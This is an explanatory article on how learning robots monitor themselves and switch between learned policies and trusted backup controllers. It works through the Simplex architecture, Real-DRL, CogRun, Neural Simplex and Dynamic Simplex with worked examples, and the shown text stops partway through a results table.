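# How learning robots monitor themselves: hand-designed and learned rules for switching between trusted and adaptive behaviour

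## What a self-monitoring robot has to decide

A learning robot gets at least part of its behaviour from training on data, whereas a conventional robot follows rules that people wrote. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that engineers mostly kept conventional robots in closed settings such as factories, where an emergency stop button could end an incident. A learning robot can work in less orderly places, such as homes and restaurants, but its designers cannot list in advance everything it will do there. It therefore needs a monitor, a component that tracks the robot during operation and applies rules for handing over control, re-learning or stopping. Researchers on cognitive architectures call this metacognition. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) identify 36 software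 architectures that also keep a memory of their self-observation.

A walking robot shows what the monitor is for. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, with 8,192 simulated copies practising in parallel for about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The training produced a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy takes in 45 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the tilt and turning rate of the body, the commanded velocity) and outputs target angles for 12 joints. It has no camera input, so it cannot detect a change in the ground until a foot lands on it.

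Suppose this robot walks off a dry path onto wet leaves. The same push of the leg now moves the body differently, and the policy may never have trained on such a slippery surface. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those it now meets. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats both sets of conditions as probability distributions over inputs and correct outputs, and any difference between them as a shift. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a delivery drone that learned to see from daytime images flies at night. The relation between input and output can change too, for example when a drone's motors wear out and its model of its own motion becomes inaccurate.

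Besides weather and ground, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists faults in the robot itself and changes of job as causes. For example, a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot meet different conditions in the same hospital. Even the dry path differs from the simulator. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) explains that motors heat up, signals arrive late, and real feet are soft, while simulated feet are usually rigid. The leaves also arrive in the middle of a run. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot models, tests such runtime shifts separately from shifts present before the robot starts.

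One remedy is to let the robot keep training where it is. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021), a quadruped trained in simulation made very little forward progress on a lawn and tended to trip and fall when it walked backwards. Further training on the lawn markedly improved its walking. In *SHOES* (2026), a legged robot trained on its own hardware for 30,000 steps to walk in shoes, with limits on what it could try. No run needed an emergency intervention.

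A learning policy is one that comes from training and may still be changing while the robot works. Nobody has verified it, and verification is hard. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that neural networks are difficult to interpret and generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings. A trusted controller is a simpler controller, or a fixed response such as stopping, that engineers have argued or proved to be safe within stated limits. The Simplex architecture, an established design, keeps a trusted controller on standby behind a more capable one. Even a fixed response needs a safety argument, because a drone that lands whenever its vision fails may land on a busy road, as Sinha and colleagues warn.

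### The four decisions

On the leaves, the monitor has to decide whether conditions are still familiar. It can compare current joint readings with those from training, or check conditions against a written boundary. For automated cars, this boundary is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the car may drive itself.

The robot also has to decide which controller should be in charge. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor detects that a learned component is facing conditions it can't handle. An alarm is therefore useful only if the robot responds to it well. Switching to the trusted behaviour too readily is also a problem, because a robot that crouches and waits at every patch of leaves won't finish its round.

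A robot also has to decide whether to re-learn. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a two-legged robot on a plastic sheet coated with oil, a surface more slippery than anything in its training. The original policy failed in every trial. The team gathered about 30 minutes of data on the robot by running 20 different policies under the new conditions, then retrained the policy, which succeeded in all five trials. Five trials is a small number, but a change from no successes to all successes is unlikely to be luck. Retraining this way is a lot of effort for crossing three metres of leaves, but it may be well worth it for a robot that will work on oily floors all year.

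Finally, the robot has to decide when to stop learning, because more training can do harm. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot, trained to improve its average score over ten tasks, that gets worse at sweeping because gains in loading dishwashers outweigh the loss. One simple solution is to fix the amount of training beforehand. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system for robot arms that alternates between work and retraining for a number of rounds set at the start.

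These decisions have different deadlines. A slipping robot has to change controllers in a fraction of a second, while re-learning and stopping can wait until the run is over, and sometimes for days. The decisions also need different evidence, so judging whether a situation is familiar does not settle the others.

Naik and colleagues' trials show that a surface can be new to a policy without being dangerous. On a wet vinyl sheet, used to imitate ice, a policy trained at one fixed friction value fell in three trials out of ten, while a policy trained over a range of friction values never fell. In a hall built to resemble the surface of the Moon, a policy trained without any variation met two surfaces unlike anything in its simulator. It did well on the level ground but fell in nine trials out of ten on the side of a slope.

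Robots can also fail in familiar conditions. Zhang and colleagues recorded 25 failed block-stacking runs and 25 successful ones, all with ordinary arrangements of blocks. They write that robot arms often fail in normal set-ups because a grip slips, something blocks the camera's view or small errors add up. Even when no shift has occurred, a model can go wrong on a rare input because its training data held too few examples of it.

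Researchers disagree about what a monitor should look for. A novelty detector learns what successful runs look like and flags anything that differs. It needs no recorded failures, which are expensive and sometimes destructive to collect, and it can warn before anything goes wrong. *SAFE* (2025) argues that this approach is too restrictive for general-purpose robot policies, because they regularly face unseen tasks and the detector would treat each one as a failure. It proposes a detector trained on both successful and failed runs.

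*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) uses only successful runs but considers only the relations that matter for the task, such as the one between gripper and object. Over three real tasks, its detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs passed) of 73.4%, against 65.2% for the best rival tested. The narrower focus helps, but an average error rate of about a quarter is still high for a robot working near people.

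### The parts of a criterion

Every monitor needs a criterion with five parts. The signal is what the monitor measures, such as the tilt of the robot's body. The score is a number computed from the signal, such as the average tilt over the last few readings. The threshold is the value at which the score indicates a problem. The persistence rule states how long the score must stay past the threshold before the robot acts, and the response is the action it takes.

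An engineer can write most of this in a single line. Signal temporal logic, a notation that Manganaris and colleagues review, combines a function of the robot's state, a threshold and a time interval. For the robot on the leaves, the line might be "always, over the next 0.5 seconds, tilt ≥ 20°", with crouching as the response. A trigger is hand-designed if the engineer chose the signal, the score and the threshold. Common examples are speed limits, torque limits and virtual fences around a robot's workspace. *Dynamic Locomotion on Slippery Ground* (2019) describes a more elaborate design in which a statistical model estimates whether a quadruped's feet are slipping, and the controller responds by adjusting how the legs give under load and how they use the available friction.

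In a learned criterion, the score, the threshold or both come from data or automatic computation. The quadruped in *SAC-Loco* (2025) has one policy that yields when somebody pushes it and a "safe" policy that specialises in recovery. To build the score, the researchers ran the yielding policy in simulation under random commands and disturbances and collected the dangerous states that resulted. They then started the safe policy from those states, recorded whether the robot recovered, and trained a network to predict the outcome. When the network's output drops below a fixed number, the robot switches to the safe policy. The score is learned, but people designed the response and the rule that triggers it. The safe policy is also trained, so it is a trusted controller only in a loose sense.

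The robot-arm system of Zhang and colleagues mixes the two approaches more thoroughly. Its policy contains a learned function, the energy *E*, which rates a candidate sequence of movements for the situation at hand. The robot starts from a random candidate *x*₀ and improves it in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises *E*, until it arrives at the sequence *x̂* that it will begin to carry out. Training on demonstrations also determines how much energy a candidate should still have to gain when it is a fraction *τ* of the way along. Call that amount, per unit of squared distance between start and end, *C*(*τ*). The score is the average, over the steps *k*, of

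|(*E*(*x̂*) − *E*(*x*ₖ)) / ‖*x̂* − *x*₀‖² − *C*(*τ*ₖ)|.

It stays small while the search for a movement proceeds as it did in training, and grows when the search departs from that pattern.

So the energy comes from data, but people chose the formula. For their simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues computed the threshold from 1,203 recorded runs, aiming for false alarms on about 10% of good runs. Setting a threshold this way is called calibration, and conformal prediction is a version with a statistical guarantee. Their persistence rule requires several high scores in a row. On the real robot, an expert then takes over, and the recording of the rescue is used in the next round of training. The labels "hand-designed" and "learned" therefore describe parts of a robot better than they describe whole robots.

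### False alarms, misses and delay

A monitor can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong, or miss a real problem. Detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm, matters as much as either error, because a correct alarm can come too late. On the slope in the lunar hall, the robot fell within a couple of seconds, but other failures take longer to become apparent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses one detector for erratic movement, which checks whether successive plans agree, and another for lack of progress. The progress detector has to observe the robot for longer, because a stalled robot looks normal at any single moment.

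The persistence rule trades these errors against each other. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses consecutive unfamiliar observations as its warning sign, because recent policies often cope with brief ones. But waiting for several observations delays the robot's response, and Sinha and colleagues say the designer has to ask how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure.

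To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues calculate it over whole runs by trying every threshold and counting how many failing and good runs would have raised an alarm at each. With a persistence rule of three high scores in a row their AUROC was 0.89, and with thirteen it was 0.93. The longer rule did not make the alarms later overall, presumably because they could lower the threshold for the same rate of false alarms. When they scored runs by the final value of the learned energy function instead of applying their hand-designed formula to it, the AUROC at three in a row fell to 0.52, close to chance.

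A monitor with a high AUROC can still give too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose that a monitor checks the robot ten times a second through an eight-hour shift, which makes 288,000 checks. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, there will be about 288 false alarms per shift, or one every 100 seconds. Requiring three alarming checks in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every 3,500 shifts if the errors were independent. But they seldom are, because whatever caused the first error, such as a loose sensor, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The actual reduction is therefore smaller, and the designer has to measure it.

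Counting whole runs brings out another difficulty. Let 2% of runs fail, and let the monitor catch 90% of the failures while raising false alarms on 5% of the good runs. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 failing runs | 18 | 2 |
| 980 good runs | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real. The monitor is as accurate as its two percentages suggest. It catches nearly all of the failures and flags only a small share of good runs, but good runs are so common that the false alarms outnumber the real ones.

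Published tests can hide this effect because researchers need many failures to measure how well a monitor works. At one setting, Zhang and colleagues' monitor caught 77.9% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 8.5% of good ones, with an overall accuracy of 87.5%. These figures imply that about 29% of the test runs failed and that roughly four in five alarms were real. On a robot that fails in 2% of its runs, the same monitor would give about 16 true alarms and 83 false ones per 1,000 runs, so only one alarm in six would be real. An operator might tolerate that many false alarms if each one caused a short pause, but probably not if each one called in a human expert.

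## Switching to a trusted controller by a fixed rule

A human expert is too slow to catch a robot that is already slipping, so the response to an urgent alarm has to be automatic. Often an engineer writes a rule in advance that switches the robot to the trusted controller when a measured quantity crosses a fixed threshold. Many such rules follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that factories could change their software safely.

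### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The line manager persuaded the company not to use it, because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The usual protection against computer faults is to run identical programs on several computers and use the majority's output, but this doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new program makes the system fail.

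Simplex avoids this problem by pairing two controllers that do not have to agree. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is trusted but usually performs worse. A decision module tracks the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one is about to cause trouble. On a learning robot, the advanced controller is the learning policy, and the decision module is part of the monitor.

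Sha and his colleagues demonstrated the idea on a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Crenshaw (2008) credits Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, with the general form, in which a system keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The article recommends using a well-understood classical controller that gives up performance for stability as the baseline.

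*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates switching by a fixed rule with a sorting example. Engineers who have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange the items, check that the result is in order, and set a timer. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

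There may be no quick test of whether a steering command is right, so Sha's monitor instead checks where the command would take the machine. It rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller could not stabilise, and lets the rest through, even poor ones. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

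The trusted controller also needs protection from the software it may have to replace. In the 1995 design, all communication with the rest of the system can pass through a "safety unit". This unit can also have a higher priority on the processor, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot block it.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as those that process language and images. They argue that a good benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine will fail safely in unfamiliar conditions. Their paper is a research agenda, so evidence on how well the design works has to come from experiments with smaller networks.

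### The recoverable region

A trusted controller can save the robot only if it takes over while the robot is still in the recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this region as the largest set of safe states *R* such that, if the robot is in *R* and the trusted controller acts, the next state is also in *R*. If the trusted controller takes over inside *R* and the robot moves as the model predicts, every later state is also in *R*, so the robot stays safe indefinitely.

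One example is a small wheeled rover whose trusted controller begins by braking as hard as it can. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. It can reach 0.8 m/s and brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed and 0.05 m from half speed. The required distance to an obstacle also includes 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away at full speed, or 0.26 m away at half speed.

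The monitor has to switch before the rover leaves this region. Phan and colleagues list three ways to decide when. The engineer can shrink the region by the farthest the state could move in one time step and have the monitor switch whenever the robot is outside the smaller region. The monitor can instead simulate the proposed command for one step and check whether the result is inside the region, as the rover does every tenth of a second. If the outcome of a command is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the robot could reach in one step and switch if any of them is outside the region.

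### Real-DRL's rule, step by step

The recoverable region is much harder to work out for a legged robot than for a rover that only has to brake. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a simpler shape, a box inside another box, and lets a policy learn on the robot while the rule protects it. DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards.

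1. The engineer sets the safety limits. The safety set contains every state *s* with −*c* < *C*·*s* < *c*, where *s* lists the robot's measured quantities as deviations from their targets, *C* selects or combines them, and *c* holds the limits. For the real quadruped, forward speed had to stay within 0.6 m/s of the commanded speed and body height within 0.12 m of its target.

2. The engineer multiplies every limit by a factor *η* between 0 and 1. The smaller box that results is the self-learning space. With *η* = 0.6, it ends at a speed error of 0.36 m/s and a height error of 7.2 cm. The space between the two boxes is the buffer zone.

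3. Inside the smaller box, the learning policy controls the robot and keeps training.

4. When the state reaches the boundary of the smaller box, the trusted controller takes over. It reads the current state and chooses a new target by multiplying that state by a second factor *χ*, also between 0 and 1, so that the target lies inside the smaller box. It then updates its physics model, computes how strongly to react to each error, and steers toward the target.

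5. When the state is back inside the smaller box, the learning policy regains control. The activation period, the time for which the trusted controller is in charge, has no preset length and depends on how long the recovery takes.

The robot also records what the trusted controller does during a takeover and trains the learning policy on the recordings. These recordings make up a larger share of each training batch when the robot is nearer its limits. Dangerous moments are rare, so without this adjustment they would make up very little of the training data.

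Mao and colleagues prove that, if the error of the physics model stays below a stated bound, the trusted controller will keep the robot inside the safety set, use only permitted commands and eventually return the robot to the smaller box. A weakness of the proof is that it sets no deadline for this return. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, make this criticism of existing backup controllers in general, and design theirs to correct the system's course by a deadline.

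The proof also requires the takeover to begin inside the region around the target where the trusted controller's guarantee holds. This region extends a fraction *θ* of each limit in either direction, so the settings must satisfy *η* < *θ* + *χη*. The settings for one test system, a cart that balances a pole, satisfy this condition narrowly, since 0.7 is less than 0.5 + 0.21. The published values for the simulated quadruped, *η* = 0.6, *θ* = 0.3 and *χ* = 0.15, fail it, since 0.6 is greater than 0.39. For the real quadruped, the paper gives *η* as 0.6 in one place and 0.3 in another. The first value fails this condition, and the second fails another condition, which limits the model's error. These may be misprints, but as published the guarantee covers only the cart and pole, and the case for the quadrupeds rests on the trials.

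For the trials on a real robot, Mao and colleagues trained a policy in simulation at 0.6 m/s and then commanded the robot to move at 0.35 m/s indoors. They also tested an earlier method from the same line of research, which varied friction and delays during training to prepare the policy for reality. With that method the robot broke the safety limits, with or without further training on the robot itself. With Real-DRL, it stayed within them. To test whether the policy had learned to be safe by itself, they switched off the trusted controller in the first and twentieth 15-second episodes. By the twentieth, after five minutes of practice, the policy could keep the robot safe alone. The robot also coped with combinations of kicks, pushes, a sudden load of about four pounds on its back, corrupted commands and a real fault in its computing platform. The results are reported as plots and videos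 without a count of trials, so there is no failure rate.

The simulated quadruped crossed rough ground with unexpected ice. After 4,500 episodes of training, the outcomes were:

| Method | Waypoints reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real-DRL | 4 | finished in 45.3 s, using 21,742 J |
| Its trusted controller alone | 4 | finished in 55.5 s, using 26,818 J |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | collided |
| Runtime assurance, another Simplex-style design | 2 | fell |
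| Phy-DRL, learning without a backup | 1 | collided |
| CLF-DRL, learning without a backup | 0 | fell |

The most useful comparison is between the combination and the trusted controller alone. Both finished safely, but the combination took 18% less time and used 19% less energy, and such savings are the reason for having a learning policy. The table gives only one outcome for each method, so it is weak evidence of how often any of them would fall.

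Mao and colleagues removed parts of the design on the cart and pole to see what each contributed. Without the recordings of the trusted controller, the policy learned more slowly and less steadily and earned lower rewards. Removing the extra weight on dangerous moments made the policy less safe in a setting that had made up only 10% of its training. With the full design, the trusted controller rarely had to act after episode 50.

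### How wide the buffer has to be

The buffer is needed because no takeover is instant. Sensors take readings at intervals, messages and calculations take time, and motors respond late. Suppose a robot must stay within 0.5 m of the centre of a path, and the engineer chooses a factor of 0.7. The trigger then fires at 0.35 m, which leaves a buffer of 0.15 m. If the total delay is 0.2 s and the robot is drifting sideways at 0.4 m/s, it covers 0.08 m before the trusted controller has any effect, and 0.07 m of the buffer remains. At 0.8 m/s it covers 0.16 m in the same time and crosses the limit, so a factor of 0.7 is too high for that speed.

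Stopping takes up more of the buffer. If the robot can brake its sideways motion as hard as Phan and colleagues' rover, at 1.6 m/s², it needs another 0.05 m at the lower speed, for a total of 0.13 m, and stops with 2 cm to spare. At the higher speed it needs another 0.2 m, for a total of 0.36 m. The trigger would then have to fire at 0.14 m, a factor of 0.28, and the learning policy could use little more than a quarter of the path. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it increases faster than the distance covered during the delay, which is proportional to speed.

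An engineer could set the factor for the highest speed the robot will ever reach, but this wastes space whenever the robot moves more slowly. The trigger could instead depend on speed, as the rover's does. Real-DRL's limits allow a version of this, because a row of *C* can combine quantities. For example, an engineer could limit position plus 0.3 times velocity, so that a robot moving outward quickly triggers the takeover earlier. The limits in Mao and colleagues' experiments, however, treat each quantity separately.

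Faster computing also helps. At each takeover, Real-DRL has to solve an optimisation problem to obtain its new controller, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime, so whether the same rule is safe can depend on the computer. Mao and colleagues' own solver took 14 ms on a desktop computer, 36 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin (a small computer made for robots) and 150 ms on a Raspberry Pi. At 0.8 m/s, the robot moves about 1 cm in 14 ms and 12 cm in 150 ms. A standard solver took 509 ms on the Raspberry Pi, long enough for the robot to move 41 cm.

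### CogRun: blending before switching

Two of Real-DRL's developers later worked on a different design, CogRun. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) gives a switching rule that, as stated, has no inner boundary. The learning policy controls the robot while the state is inside the safety set, and the trusted controller does so while it is outside. Read literally, this means the trusted controller takes over only after the robot has broken a limit. The rule makes sense only if the engineer sets the limits well short of real danger, which puts the buffer outside the safety set instead of inside it. In the forest experiments, for example, the robot had to stay at least 1.2 m away from obstacles.

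CogRun also changes the robot's behaviour gradually before the switch. The system looks up what the trusted controller did in similar situations, averages those actions, and mixes the result with the command from the neural network:

command = (1 − *w*) × network's action + *w* × remembered safe action.

The weight *w* is 0 at the ideal state and reaches 1 at or before the limit. When only one quantity is limited, *w* is the square of the fraction of the way the robot has moved from the ideal state to the limit. The remembered action therefore counts for 25% halfway to the limit and 81% at nine tenths of the way. The robot should already be behaving much as the trusted controller would by the time a takeover happens.

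Blending avoids a sudden jolt, but the average of two safe actions is not always safe. If the network steers left around a tree and the remembered action steers right, the average goes straight at the tree. Cai and colleagues justify blending by intuition and do not prove that the blended action is safe, so the switch is still necessary as a backup.

They tested CogRun on a quadruped in real forests, with all the computing on board. In a 30-metre navigation task among trees, dips and leaf-covered holes, the trusted controller was a route planner that avoids obstacles. Within tens of episodes, the robot was moving more smoothly and reaching the goal faster than the planner alone. In a harder task, the policy turned camera input directly into movement commands on a path of stones and packed dirt. Over 20 consecutive trips for each method, the results were:

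| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime learning machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | misprinted; at most 11 |

A dead zone is a place the robot can enter but cannot safely cross. Model predictive shielding and the runtime learning machine also pair a learning policy with a backup.

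The difference between 19 and 10 completed trips is too large to dismiss as luck, but the trips were successive episodes of a policy that was still learning, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent tests would be. The comparison also cannot show which switching rule is better, because CogRun and Real-DRL also differ in how they select training data and in their blending. Cai and colleagues tested those two features separately in a simulated off-road vehicle, with five random starting points and 60 episodes for each. Selecting past experiences by similarity, frequency and recency earned higher rewards than selecting them at random, and adding blending raised rewards further. They did not test the same system with and without an inner boundary.

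### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues explain that in classical Simplex systems, once the advanced controller had proposed an unrecoverable action, it stayed off until a person turned it on again. This made sense for factory software because the system treated the advanced controller as a black box and could not correct it, so the same program would probably have made the same mistake in the same situation. But a robot that stays under its trusted controller after the first mistake may never finish its task.

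The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the policy while the trusted controller is in charge. The policy still proposes actions, but the system simulates each one for a single step instead of sending it to the motors, and calculates the reward it would have earned. If the action would have made the trusted controller take over, the system records a large penalty (−20,000 for the rover). The policy can therefore learn from its mistakes without endangering the real machine.

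Phan and colleagues ran the simulated rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup controller took over in 456 of the runs, which gave about 71,000 rounds of retraining. They tested the policy without the backup before and after retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points. Retraining cut the number of runs that would have needed a takeover from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on places where the policy was going wrong. The obstacles were in the same positions throughout, so the tests did not measure how well the policy would do in a new field.

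They also simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its trusted controller turns off the pump. They deliberately undertrained the policy, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it reached such a state in none of them.

It is less clear what the policy should learn from a takeover. In another simulation, Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable action with the trusted controller's action, so that the policy learned from the correction instead of the mistake. All 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable action, but none of them did when the policy was instead penalized for its own action during training. This seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' finding that recordings of the trusted controller help. The recordings probably help in Real-DRL because the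 policy also loses reward whenever it moves toward its limits, so it learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. CogRun also combines the recordings with a penalty for every takeover.

The other difficulty is deciding when to return control. Real-DRL and CogRun both return it at the same line where they took it away. If a robot stays near that line, small movements or sensor noise can switch the controllers back and forth repeatedly. Real-DRL takes 30 readings a second, so its trusted controller could take over up to 15 times a second, and each takeover requires computing a new controller. The robot may jerk as the commands alternate. Badly timed switching can also destabilise a machine that either controller could keep stable by itself.

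The usual way to prevent immediate repeat takeovers is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The rover's trusted controller takes over at 0.41 m from an obstacle at full speed, but gives control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, so another takeover cannot follow immediately. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha also use two adjustable thresholds to switch between a certified and an uncertified controller, and prove that the combined system settles where it should from any starting state.

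A waiting time also limits how often control switches, without a second line. If the robot has to stay inside the boundary for half a second before the learning policy returns, there can be at most two takeovers a second. With random sensor noise there will be far fewer, because 15 readings in a row would have to fall on the safe side. For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues' system instead simulates the policy for the next ten time units and returns control only if no takeover would occur. They found that the exact distance or time made little difference, so an engineer does not have to tune it finely.

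The delay should apply only to the return to the adaptive controller. If the persistence rules that reduce a monitor's false alarms also delayed the trusted controller's takeover, they would use up the buffer. A late return only means more time under the slower trusted controller.

### When the physics model is wrong

The main objection to all of these designs is that the trusted controller is only as reliable as its model of the robot and the ground. The rover's rule, for example, assumes that it can brake at 1.6 m/s², which would stop it from full speed in 0.2 m. On wet leaves that allow only 0.8 m/s², it needs 0.4 m. If it starts to brake 0.41 m from an obstacle, it stops 1 cm short, but if the leaves allow only 0.7 m/s², it hits the obstacle. The switching rule works as designed in both cases, and the monitor cannot detect the problem until the rover fails to slow down as expected. A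 learning policy is also most likely to need the trusted controller on new terrain, so the two controllers can fail together.

Mao and colleagues reply that the model can be updated. At each takeover, Real-DRL enters the latest sensor readings into the equations of motion and computes a new controller from the result. In a simulated field of loose stones, a trusted controller with a fixed model could not keep the quadruped safe, but one with an updated model could, even when the robot received sudden kicks. The demonstration is on video, again without a count of trials.

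For the quadruped, the update changes only the body's angles in the equations. These equations model the robot as a single rigid block and have no term for ground friction. Anything they leave out, such as ice or soft soil, counts as model error, which the proof assumes is below a fixed bound.

Real-DRL has a second defence for cases where the error exceeds that bound. At each step, the system compares the state the model predicted with the state the sensors measured. If the difference is too large, it adds a correction to the next command. This assumes that the error will be almost the same one step later, which is reasonable at 30 readings a second on steady ground but less so when a foot suddenly loses its grip. The correction also has to act through the legs, so a larger command will not help much if the feet can't push against the ice.

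The forest trips suggest that these defences are not enough on difficult ground. The robot lost its balance in 7 of 20 trips under Real-DRL. Two of the people who ran the comparison had developed Real-DRL, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result. Under CogRun, the robot never fell in the same forest. CogRun's trusted controller included Real-DRL's adaptive physics controller in that task, so its better result may owe more to a learning policy that got into unsafe situations less often than to a trusted controller that recovered from them more reliably.

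### What the engineer has to supply

A fixed switching rule needs no recorded failures and no training data of its own. In exchange, it needs a good deal of knowledge about the machine. For a system like Real-DRL, the engineer has to provide:

- the safety limits, and a sensor or estimator for every quantity they mention;
- the permitted range of commands to the motors;
- the factor that sets the inner boundary, based on the highest speed, the total delay and the stopping distance;
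- equations of motion for the robot;
- a bound on how wrong those equations can be;
- the trusted controller's own settings, with a check that they satisfy the conditions of the proof;
- a rule for returning control, preferably with a second threshold or a waiting time;
- a computer that can run the trusted controller on time, whatever the learning software is doing.

CogRun replaces the inner boundary with more cautious limits and uses a route planner as the trusted controller in its navigation task. The Neural Simplex Architecture needs a simulator accurate enough to predict the result of each command one step ahead.

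Most of these items are routine to establish. An engineer can measure a delay or a stopping distance in an afternoon, but the bound on the model's error is much harder to justify. Mao and colleagues set it to 0.01 for the real quadruped and 0.0008 for the simulated one, and do not report measuring either value. An engineer could estimate the bound from a few days of driving if the robot stays on one factory floor, but a robot that learns in a forest needs a bound that holds on ground where nobody has taken measurements.

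## Learning or computing the switching rule

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) uses a hand-written rule to switch an automated car between a conventional feedback controller and a neural network. If the car's tracking error stays above 1 for 0.3 seconds, the network takes over. If the error stays below 0.5 for 0.5 seconds, the feedback controller returns. The network can drive for at most 3 seconds at a time, and a 1-second cooldown limits repeated switching. These six numbers may need retuning for a different car or different roads.

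Researchers have tried to replace such numbers by planning each switch, computing the boundary with proofs, learning from experience which states are recoverable, or learning a safety function and testing it while the robot runs. All these methods leave some choices to the engineer. They differ more in how much protection remains when the learned part is wrong.

### Planning the return

A robot that returns late to its main controller only loses speed, so it can take longer to decide on the return than on the switch to safety. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) use this difference in a simulated self-driving car. The car's main controller is a neural network that drives from three forward cameras, and its safety controller is an autopilot built into the simulator.

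The system compares the two controllers whenever something relevant changes, such as the road, the weather, the traffic, the state of a sensor or the output of a monitor. An alarm therefore prompts a comparison and does not force a switch by itself. A second neural network, which learned from 164 hours of simulated driving, predicts each controller's speed and its likelihood of a collision. The score is

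score = *α*₁ × speed − *α*₂ × collision likelihood,

with both weights set to 1. If the autopilot scores higher, the car starts the switch at once, slowing down first if it is going too fast for the autopilot.

The weights determine how much a collision counts against speed. Suppose the main controller would average 0.8 of top speed with a 30% chance of a collision, and the autopilot 0.5 of top speed with a 5% chance. The scores are 0.5 and 0.45, so the car stays with the main controller, even though it is six times as likely to crash. If *α*₂ were 2, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.4, and the car would switch to the autopilot.

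To decide on the return, the system looks further ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones:

1. The search starts from the current state, with two options: stay with the autopilot or return to the main controller.
2. Statistical models sample what might happen next, including changes in weather and traffic, camera faults and new alarms. The map supplies the road ahead.
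3. Each imagined step earns the score above, minus a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far.
4. The system repeats this 500 times, looking ahead over the next three stretches of road, and picks the option that does best over the whole period.

Luo and colleagues tested each design 30 times on each of four tracks. They then repeated the test with a fault that blocked the centre camera from a random moment onward. The table gives the number of runs, out of 120, that the car failed to finish.

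| Design | Cameras working | Centre camera blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 32 | 72 |
| Autopilot alone | 30 | 30 |
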